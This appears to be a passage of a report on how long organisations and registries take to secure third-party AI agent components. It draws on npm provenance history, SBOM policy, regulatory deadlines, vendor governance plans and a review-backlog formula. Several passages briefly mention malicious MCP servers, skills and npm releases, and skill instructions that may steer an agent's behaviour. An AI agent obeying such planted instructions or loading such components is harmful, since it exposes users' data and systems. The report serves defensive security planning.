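In May 2026, *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found signed build records on the latest release of only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry (npm, PyPI, RubyGems or Rust's crates.io). Santos-Grueiro found provenance on at least one release of 43 per cent of the npm packages in three samples. The results are compatible because Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and one of the samples favoured projects that publish often. The lower figures are better for describing a whole registry, and the 43 per cent figure is better for describing packages under active development.

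Customers were slow to use the records too. In November 2025 pnpm, the alternative installer, introduced an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. By then npm had offered provenance for more than two years. The rule can work only if earlier releases had such evidence, and Santos-Grueiro found that just 17.5 per cent of attacked npm packages had earlier releases with it. The rule also blocked the latest version of 1.6 per cent of the most popular packages, mostly because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

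A much simpler control, refusing every release less than a day old, would have done better against the same attacks. It would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. A waiting period needs no cooperation from publishers, but it works only if somebody else notices the attack in time. A one-day wait would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which went unreported for eight days.

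Solarin and colleagues tested a more demanding use of provenance by rebuilding packages from their source code and comparing the results with the published files. Among the npm packages they managed to rebuild, 73 per cent of those with provenance matched, compared with 53 per cent of those without. When the team rebuilt the same packages with and without the provenance information, using it raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that adopt provenance. An organisation that requires provenance may therefore be selecting careful publishers more than checking their work.

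Maintainers also had practical reasons to hold back from trusted publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, judged that the feature was not ready for critical ones. Its *Publishing securely on npm* points out that maintainers with hundreds of packages had to set up each one by hand, and that an intruder who took over an account could turn the feature off. In February 2026, about six months after the feature's release, GitHub added a way to set up many packages at once.

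GitHub had intended to let trusted publishing spread "organically", but its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) acknowledges that attackers were not waiting. GitHub has since changed its approach. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), many of the changes it made between March and July 2026 alter defaults instead of only adding options. For example, Dependabot, GitHub's update service, now waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

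### MCP and skills on npm's timetable

MCP turned two in November 2026, and skills are not yet 14 months old. npm was MCP's age in autumn 2011, six years before it offered two-factor login. If MCP registries followed npm's pace, they would offer two-factor login in late 2032, require it for leading publishers in early 2037 and cancel old tokens in early 2041.

That projection is already wrong in places. Many MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages and inherit whatever controls those registries enforce, although Badlani and Bansal write that the agent ecosystem has none of npm's controls. The official MCP registry and ClawHub also have some checks. Badlani and Bansal's claim is more accurate for skills that people copy from a public folder and servers that run on a publisher's own machines, because a package registry's rules don't apply to either.

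### SBOMs in the United States

An executive order in May 2021 made SBOMs part of US federal purchasing policy. The policy had four parts, which people often confuse: the order, the guidance that explained it, what vendors did to comply, and what buyers did with the results.

Guidance came quickly. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had been developing SBOMs with industry since 2018, listed their minimum contents in July 2021, two months after the order. NIST published a broader framework for secure software development in February 2022.

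Vendors' compliance took longer. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memoranda issued in 2022 and 2023 to collect attestations from their software suppliers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). An attestation here is a vendor's signed statement that it follows NIST's practices, not a signed build record. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the standard form in March 2024, 34 months after the order.

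The form does not seem to have been hard to complete. Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find attestation "especially burdensome", and that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly qualify. SAFECode represents established software companies, so small suppliers may have found it harder. If Lipner is right, most of the 34 months were spent deciding what to ask for.

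OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026, saying they had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The government had already dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The government-wide requirement to use the form ended 22 months after the form's release.

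The 2022 memorandum made attestations compulsory but left each agency to decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well, and agencies can still do so. GovCIO Media's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting* therefore overstates the change when it describes the new policy as making SBOMs an option instead of a requirement. Under OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), an agency that writes SBOMs into a contract for a cloud platform should require the provider to supply one for the live system on request. This would be useful for hosted agent tools too. Agencies still have to keep inventories of their software.

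The guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) has continued after the requirement ended. In July 2026 CISA published a new list of minimum contents for an SBOM. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that this list replaces the 2021 version.

The fourth part, use by buyers, is where the protection comes from, because an SBOM helps only when someone compares it with a list of known flaws and fixes any they find. The federal memoranda set rules for collecting documents, but a count of those documents would not show how often buyers checked for flaws and fixed them. The SBOM record therefore includes a start date and several dates for paperwork, but no date on which the control began to work.

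### How long lawmakers give firms

npm and the SBOM orders mostly concern the people who supply software. Rules on supplier risk are closer to the position of a company that uses agents, because they require firms to change how they choose, record and monitor what they buy. Each rule's transition period, the time between the final text and the first day of the duty, reflects a judgement by officials who have usually consulted the firms affected.

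| Rule | Final text | Duties begin | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force January 2023 | January 2025 | 24 months |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force December 2024 | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for most other duties | 21 and 36 months |
| Australia's CPS 230 | July 2023 | July 2025, and by July 2026 for existing contracts | Almost 24 and 36 months |
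| Basel Committee principles on third-party risk | December 2025 | No date set | None |
| Singapore's proposals on supplier risk | Consultation in 2026 | Depends on the final text | Not settled by a consultation |

DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, include certain terms in those contracts, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. Firms had two years' notice, which turned out to be tight. In 2024 the EU's financial supervisors ran a voluntary trial of the registers with about a thousand firms. Only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed every data check, though about half of the rest failed fewer than five of 116 checks. The EU also published the final template for the register less than seven weeks before the duty began.

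DORA has applied since January 2025, and supervisors now get a regular count of failures from its incident reports. Waghmare and Sufi cite 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, with 29 per cent attributed to third parties. Without comparable figures from before the law, supervisors can't tell from the count whether the new controls have helped.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of products with digital parts, including software. They will have to choose outside components carefully, including open-source ones, and draw up an SBOM covering at least the components their product uses directly. Their duty to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting starts earlier than the rest. A company that sells an agent with built-in skills is likely to fall under the act, but one that only uses the agent will not become a manufacturer by adding a skill for its own staff.

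CPS 230 is a standard from Australia's financial regulator on operational risk, including the risk from important suppliers. The regulator first proposed a start date of January 2024, then moved it to July 2025. For existing contracts, the supplier rules applied from the next renewal or from July 2026, whichever came first. The whole standard is now in force. The extra year for existing contracts suggests that renegotiating contracts is one of the slowest parts of supplier control. An organisation doesn't have to renegotiate a contract for a free skill, but it still has to find out which agents use it.

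The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, addressed nine of its twelve principles to banks and three to supervisors. The principles replace 2005 guidance for banks and take effect only as national authorities adopt them, so they don't provide an estimate of how long controls take to build. Singapore's consultation doesn't provide a firm estimate either, because the final rules may differ from the proposals. When the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued notices on banks' outsourcing in December 2023, it gave banks twelve months to comply.

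The official estimates behind these rules range from one to three years. They probably overstate the time needed to control agent components alone, since DORA and CPS 230 also require work on testing, business continuity and governance. But a typical company may need longer than a financial firm, because financial firms already had outsourcing rules and staff to apply them. Deadlines also reflect negotiation as well as technical judgement, and officials sometimes get them wrong, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk duties, which it had to postpone.

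### How far these cases can be trusted

This is a small set of well-known examples. npm is the world's largest package registry and is often attacked, so it had unusually strong reasons to act, but also unusually many users whom changes could disrupt. Small registries that added good controls in their first year, or never added any, get much less attention.

Registries can add controls in a different order and at a different pace from npm. Microsoft's NuGet let authors sign their packages from 2018, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), while PyPI adopted signed build records in 2024, a year after npm. The NuGet and npm controls are related but different, because a NuGet signature identifies the author and npm's provenance identifies the build.

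It is harder to tell whether a control took years because it was difficult or because it was a low priority. Two-factor login was already common on other websites when npm offered it in 2017. The four years before npm made it compulsory for anyone were due more to reluctance to inconvenience volunteers, and perhaps to a small budget, than to an unsolved technical problem. An organisation that gives agent components the same low priority could take just as long. For one that treats them as urgent, the 16-year figure is almost irrelevant, and the 78 and 351 days that GitHub needed after deciding are better guides.

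Even those figures describe a registry, and a company without a single checkpoint may need longer.

### Whether agent registries can go faster

Controls for agent tools could take less time to build because most of the techniques already exist. Badlani and Bansal list signing, verification, inventories and narrow permissions among the controls that open-source projects have already shown to work. A new registry can also require two-factor login from the first day, whereas npm had to impose it on people who had published without it for years. When npm made two-factor protection the default for new packages in December 2025, it did not change the settings of existing ones.

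The spread of trusted publishing gives a rough idea of how long package registries take to copy a control from one another. PyPI introduced it in April 2023. RubyGems followed after 8 months, crates.io and npm after 27, and NuGet after 29. Copying was much faster than waiting for a registry to reach the age at which PyPI had invented the feature. Still, three of the four needed more than two years, even with a working example to study and recommendations from an industry group.

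The first of three main arguments on the other side is that agent components have spread faster. npm had about 550,000 packages eight years after Schlueter's proposal. SkillsMP listed almost as many skills within five months of Anthropic introducing the format. A skill may be a single page of text, so the counts don't represent equal amounts of software, but each entry still needs some kind of check. Badlani and Bansal report similar growth for MCP, from roughly 100 servers at launch to more than 10,000 active public ones by the end of 2025.

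Secondly, agent components often get wider permissions than software libraries do. Badlani and Bansal note that a malicious library has whatever access its host program has, while a skill runs inside an agent that may already hold the user's email, calendar and files. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because for years an npm package could run a script during installation with all the access of the programmer who installed it. GitHub announced only in June 2026 that npm would block such scripts by default.

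The argument from text is the strongest of the three. A company can use a signature to detect changes to a skill's instructions, but not to predict what an agent will do after reading them. The same signed text may have a different effect when the company switches AI models. The signature also doesn't cover a web page that the agent later reads because of the skill's instructions. npm never had to solve either problem, so organisations have no finished control to copy.

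A registry that copies existing controls also inherits their known weaknesses. In May 2026, attackers published the malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance, less than three years after npm made provenance generally available. Badlani and Bansal cite a press report that 633 malicious npm versions passed provenance checks on a single day later that month. A skill registry that spent two years reproducing npm's 2025 controls would be defending against outdated attacks. It would do better to start with npm's more recent additions, such as staged publishing, which requires a maintainer to approve each release with a second factor before anyone can install it.

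Agent registries should therefore be able to secure publishers' accounts and releases much faster than npm did. This should take months if they make it a priority, or two to three years if they move at the pace at which package registries copied trusted publishing. This estimate does not cover instructions that change an agent's behaviour or hosted tools that change without a new release. Companies will still need their own controls for those.

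## Why estimates of the time needed differ

Published estimates of how long companies need to build their own controls run from 30 days to several years, and the comparison with npm gives 15 years. Much of the spread arises because some people are timing a first version in one firm, while others are timing a control over every agent, a standard shared by many firms, or a law in force.

### Plans for the first 90 days

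Several plans from vendors and consultants allow 90 days. *The 90-day agent governance implementation playbook* (david, 2026), written for Roval, which sells a registry for agents, describes one in detail. In the first month, the company finds its agents, names an owner for each and cancels unneeded credentials. In the second, it writes four short policies, chooses software and tries the process on its ten riskiest agents. In the third, it extends the process to every agent it has found and automates the checks. Full maturity takes another 6 to 12 months, for a total of 9 to 15.

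This plan's timeline begins only after the company has an executive who will fund the work and a team drawn from security, compliance, legal, engineering and at least one business unit. Assembling those people could take months in a large company. The plan also concentrates on agents rather than the tools they load. Each agent's entry lists its dependencies, but none of the four policies covers how to review a skill or an MCP server before an agent uses it.

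The Agentic Enterprise's *The 30/60/90*, a book chapter, has a more modest aim for the same period. By day 90 the company should have someone in charge, a list of gaps, a funded twelve-month plan and one agent in production with all its tool calls logged. The chapter advises against running even a second pilot. It leaves work that won't fit into 90 days to the second and third quarters: training the workforce, setting up a full centre of expertise, completing a readiness review for ISO/IEC 42001, and choosing and bringing in a supplier of agent-coordination software for the whole enterprise.

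One plan promises control over every known agent by day 90, while the other promises it for only one agent. Neither explains where the 90 days came from. Digital Applied, an agency with its own 90-day plan, justifies the period as "short enough to sustain executive attention". That is a sensible reason for a deadline, but it doesn't show how long the work takes. The Roval plan also allows for slippage, on the grounds that 120 days that work are better than 90 that end in collapse.

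The shortest plan, *The first 30 days of agentic AI governance* from DataRobot, which sells AI software, focuses more on components. It recommends lists of allowed tools, short-lived credentials, and the strictest permissions for high-impact capabilities, including tools that agents reach through MCP servers. A team could probably do this for a few agents in a month. But the title refers only to the first 30 days, so it would be unfair to treat that as an estimate of when the work will be finished.

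### Covering a whole organisation

Estimates for whole organisations are longer and no better supported. I would put little weight on the timetable in *Budgeting and Timeline for Full AI Governance Framework Rollout*, by the consultancy Elevate. Its summary gives a total of six to eight months, but its two main phases add up to only three to six months, and its week-by-week schedule reaches the end of a limited trial in week 12. Elevate gives no method for any of these figures and invites readers to book a call about their readiness. It also states that the EU AI Act became fully active in 2025, although the Act's first high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027.

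Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi allow twelve months for a proposed system that would check agents' actions automatically. For the first three months, the software only monitors those actions. From month three to month six, it records what it would have blocked. It starts blocking after month six, beginning with high-risk systems. This caution is reasonable, since a badly tuned block can stop legitimate work. However, the twelve months are a guess because nobody has built a prototype.

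One estimate comes from an experienced security chief who has to do the work. *How CISOs Are Building Governance for AI Already Live*, published by Sagetap, a marketplace for security products, describes a programme at a large insurance company that covers more than 60 AI projects across over 20 business entities. The programme began on 10 March 2026 with a target of September, so the security chief thought at the outset that about six months was achievable. Sagetap does not report the result. The programme covers the security of AI applications generally, and third-party components would be only one part of that work.

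Uber's system is much larger. According to Speakeasy's *2026 is the year of enterprise AI governance*, Uber's gateway and registry govern every connection between its agents and more than 10,000 internal services, and the whole governance system took years and a dedicated engineering team to build. MCP was only released in November 2024, so work on it can account for at most about two of those years. Uber also built on identity systems it already had. Speakeasy is a software vendor, so it benefits if building in-house sounds slow.

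A long wait can also reflect a badly organised process. State of AI, summarising research from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, describes a company called FinCo that took six months to approve a low-risk agent. Every project there joined the same committee queue, whatever its risk. Most of the six months was spent in that queue, so the figure overstates how long a review needs.

### When new rules would start

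Legislators and regulators make another kind of estimate when they choose the date on which duties begin. On 19 November 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of a bill on the most capable AI models, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. They regard the delay as the bill's biggest problem.

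Congress would still have to pass the bill. If it became law in June 2027, for example, most measures would start in December 2028. Even then, the bill would do little directly for a company worried about a skill written by a stranger, because it places duties on the developers of frontier models. It would make those developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might give them a reason to restrict what a skill can make an agent do.

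Some smaller tasks have shorter official deadlines. A Senate bill from September 2025 would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Hashim and colleagues also report that at the start of December 2026 the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but the audit itself will take longer.

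Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines, which cover AI agents, on 7 October 2026 and that they take effect exactly a year later. They apply to all financial institutions and are separate from the authority's unfinished proposals on supplier risk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a law firm's note on the earlier draft, explains that the authority proposed twelve months because firms differ in how mature their AI risk management is. The draft covered third-party AI risks, so the twelve months are the closest thing to a regulator's estimate of how long organisations need to build controls on third-party tools, though they apply to firms that were already supervised.

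A rule can take effect on time and still not work if the body enforcing it lacks capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework in which a US government centre would check new frontier models. The requirement would be effective only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Until it did, models would wait for checks or pass with little scrutiny, even though the law was in force.

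### The estimates side by side

The table gives the start and end of each estimate as closely as its source allows.

| Source | Time | Start | End | Method | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | 30 days | Start of programme | First checklist done | None stated | Sells AI software |
| The Agentic Enterprise | 90 days | Start of programme | One governed agent in production | None stated | None apparent |
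| Digital Applied | 90 days | Start of programme | Committee, audits and enforcement measures | Chosen to hold executives' attention | Sells services |
| david, first version | 90 days | Sponsor and team in place | Every known agent registered, with automatic checks | None stated | Roval sells an agent registry |
| david, full maturity | 9 to 15 months | As above | "Full maturity", undefined | None stated | As above |
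| AvePoint's survey | 5.92 months on average | Planned rollout of agents | Actual rollout | Respondents' recollection | Sells data governance software |
| Insurance company on Sagetap | About 6 months | 10 March 2026 | Security for more than 60 AI projects | One security chief's target | Marketplace for vendors |
| Elevate | 3 to 8 months | Readiness assessment | Framework in use | None stated | Sells consultancy |
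| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | 12 months | Search for AI systems | Automatic enforcement | None, untested proposal | None apparent |
| Uber, according to Speakeasy | "Years" | Not stated | All agent connections to internal services | One firm's experience, second-hand | Software vendor |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | 12 months | Final text | Guidelines take effect | Regulator's judgement, after consultation | None |
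| SAFE AI Act draft | 18 months for most measures | Bill becomes law | Duties begin | No explanation found | None |
| EU and Australian supplier rules | 21 to 36 months | Final text | Duties begin | Officials' judgement, after consultation | None |
| Badlani and Bansal | 15 years | npm's launch | npm cancels its oldest tokens | Historical dates | None apparent |

The estimates differ mostly because they have different end points. The hypothetical insurer, for example, needs 8 months to cover one team and 20 months to cover all its agents. A first version takes one to three months, while official transitions take one to three years. The npm figure covers the history of a shared registry, including the years when nobody was trying to build the controls.

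Some real disagreement remains about whole organisations, where estimates range from three months to several years. Part of this is due to size, as the Roval plan uses 200 agents as its example of a large backlog, whereas Uber has thousands of internal services for its agents to reach. The rest is hard to settle because no vendor or consultant in the table has published records of how long its past clients took. Commercial interests can also push estimates in either direction, since a firm selling a quick start gains from a short estimate and one selling an alternative to in-house work gains from a long one.

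Even the longer plans may stop too early. The plans from david, The Agentic Enterprise, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi include pilots, audits or monitoring, but none includes an attempt to get an unapproved component past the block. By the four stages used earlier, a company could complete any of the three without having a tested control.

### Working out the time from a backlog

A company can calculate its own rough estimate instead of borrowing one. Let *S* be the number of unreviewed components already in use. Each month, reviewers can complete *c* reviews, staff request *a* new components, and *u* approved components change enough to need another review.

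New requests and repeat reviews take up a + u of the month's capacity, which leaves c − a − u for the backlog. After t months the backlog is S − (c − a − u)t. It reaches zero when t equals

T = S / (c − a − u)

The table uses a backlog of 300 components and a capacity of 50 reviews a month.

| New requests a month (a) | Repeat reviews a month (u) | Capacity left for the backlog | Months to clear it (T) |
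|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | Never |

Doubling the new requests from 20 to 40 a month triples the time, because it removes two-thirds of the spare capacity. For the same reason, adding reviewers greatly shortens the time for a company that is barely keeping up. With 40 requests a month, raising capacity from 50 reviews to 70 cuts the time from 30 months to 10. If a + u equals c, the backlog never shrinks, and if a + u exceeds c, it grows.

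Two of the inputs, S and c, are easy to get wrong. Organisations can underestimate S. In the Roval plan, david recalls a financial firm that expected to find 15 agents and found 47. With the same spare capacity, it would need just over three times as long as planned. It is also easy to misjudge c, because reviewers usually have other jobs. Badlani and Bansal cite a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security practitioners in which 63 per cent of security alerts went unaddressed on a typical day. A team in that position has little capacity for reviewing components unless the company hires people or drops other work. The Roval plan budgets for two to three full-time staff per 100 agents.

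### What the formula leaves out

u is fixed in the formula, but in practice it rises as the approved list grows. Suppose that 5 per cent of approved components need another review each month, and that the company starts with none approved, 300 waiting, 20 new requests a month and capacity for 50 reviews a month. With u = 0, the formula gives 10 months. But after 18 months the company has about 600 approved components, which need 30 repeat reviews a month. These and the 20 new requests take up all 50 reviews, so the backlog falls to about 57 and then starts growing again. If only 2 per cent needed another review each month, the company would clear the backlog in just over a year.

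Actual components may change much more often than that. The 39 public MCP servers that Ameur and colleagues followed averaged about 15 releases each in 21 months, so 300 similar servers would produce more than 200 releases a month. A company with a capacity of 50 could not fully review every release. It would need to check most of them with quick automatic comparisons and have people look only at changes that widen what a component can do.

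This is also why c, a and u would be better measured in hours. A skill that reformats dates may take ten minutes to review and a payment server three days, but the formula counts each as one review. The formula also ignores the order of the work. If 30 of the 300 components can move money or send data out, the company in the first row of the table could review those 30 in the first month, which might remove most of the danger long before month 10. FinCo, by contrast, used a single queue, so its low-risk agent had to wait behind everything else.

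Other factors can raise or lower the estimate. Retiring unused components reduces S without any review, while discovering unknown agents increases it. If reviews are slow, staff may stop asking for approval, which lowers the recorded value of a even though unapproved components keep arriving. The formula also doesn't distinguish careless reviews from good ones. It measures time from the day reviewers begin work, so it leaves out the months a company spends finding a budget, hiring people and connecting the block to its agents.

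### Measuring the delay directly

Companies and researchers could also measure the delays as they happen. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a way to do this for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The paper is about how quickly governments notice and respond to the effects of these systems, especially on work.

Two of Liu's indicators matter most here. Reporting latency is the delay before reliable information about a deployment and its effects becomes available. Institutional response time is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count.

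Both indicators can be adapted to agent components. A company would measure reporting latency from the day an agent first loads a component to the day the component appears in the inventory. It would measure response time from a confirmed warning to a block on every agent. Liu would stop measuring response time when a formal review opened, which makes sense for a government that must follow a legal procedure. In a company, agents could keep loading a harmful component throughout the review, so the measurement should continue until the block is in place.

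Two of the recorded attacks show why it helps to measure the time taken to notice an attack separately from the time taken to respond. The harmful version of postmark-mcp was public for eight days before Koi reported it, a delay that better monitoring would have shortened. Better monitoring would not have sped up the removal of the ClawHub skill, which was still available in mid-May after JFrog reported it in March.

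Liu pairs these times with coverage, the share of deployments that the reporting includes. Coverage matters just as much for components. If the insurer blocks harmful components within two days but its inventory covers 60 per cent of its agents, the two-day figure applies only to those agents. Reporting latency can look better when the inventory is poor, because nobody can calculate it for a component that is never found. Periodic searches of laptops and network records would give at least a rough idea of how much the inventory misses.

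Liu also proposes measuring how long support takes to reach affected workers and regions, an indicator with no obvious equivalent for a malicious skill.

Hardly anyone publishes such measurements for agents. The nearest figure comes from a Kiteworks and Ponemon Institute survey, cited by Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. This measures retrieval speed, and a company might quickly retrieve a record that omits half its agents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want retrieval to take under five minutes, which would help during an incident but wouldn't make the record more complete.

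Liu also proposes a trigger that starts a response automatically. In one example, a review begins if the operating hours of a warehouse's robots rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. Liu describes these thresholds as illustrative and hasn't tested them. A company could set a similar trigger for its review team, such as adding a reviewer whenever a + u stays above 80 per cent of c for two months. Liu warns that people may game such indicators. For example, a team judged on response time could improve its score by taking longer to confirm each warning, because response time is measured only from confirmation.

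### Time needed and time available

Whether 10 months is acceptable depends on how soon somebody exploits the gap and how soon the components change so much that the control no longer fits them. There is decent evidence that the time available is short, though nobody has measured it in months.

Badlani and Bansal cite the security company Trend Micro, which found 1,467 MCP servers exposed to the internet in October 2025 and 7,000 by April 2026, nearly five times as many. The components have also changed, and by February 2026 most downloads were of tools that take actions. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than skills have existed. Another type of component could come into common use in that time.

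Those figures reflect the popularity of agents at least as much as progress in AI. The search for software flaws gives more direct evidence of that progress. On 27 March 2026 HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2013 for finding flaws in open-source software. Researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, depended on that money and paused its own rewards. Badlani and Bansal also list the curl project's departure from HackerOne as a consequence, but curl left in January, two months before the pause. Attackers can use similar AI tools, so a flaw in a popular MCP server will probably stay secret for less time than it would have a few years ago.

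Attacks can also move very fast. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike of an AI-assisted intruder moving between systems in 27 seconds, though that may well be an extreme case. The figure is more relevant to response time than to the months needed to build a control. No employee can read a warning and switch off a component in 27 seconds, so the block has to be in place before the attack.

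AI can also shorten the time needed, as Koi's two-day audit of ClawHub and the benchmark tests of scanners both suggest. Elevate claims, without giving a source, that AI cuts the time needed to collect audit evidence from one or two weeks to one or two hours. Even if that is right, somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. People also have to fix the problems that are found, and at HackerOne, finding them faster only lengthened the list waiting to be fixed.

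The backlog formula shows how the two effects work against each other. If a company has 300 unreviewed components and each month can do 50 reviews, receives 20 new requests and has 10 repeat reviews due, it needs 15 months to clear the backlog. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the number of reviews the company can do.

| Effect of AI on requests and repeat reviews | c | a | u | Months to clear the backlog |
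|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 20 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Both double | 100 | 40 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Both triple | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A company that doubles its capacity is still worse off if the incoming work triples. Such an increase is plausible because many new MCP servers already show signs of help from an AI coding agent.

A company is better placed to keep up than a public registry, because it can refuse requests. It can also block every unreviewed component from its most sensitive systems as soon as it can enforce the block, without first clearing the backlog. The 300 components would still take months to review, but in those systems the delay would inconvenience staff rather than expose customers' data.
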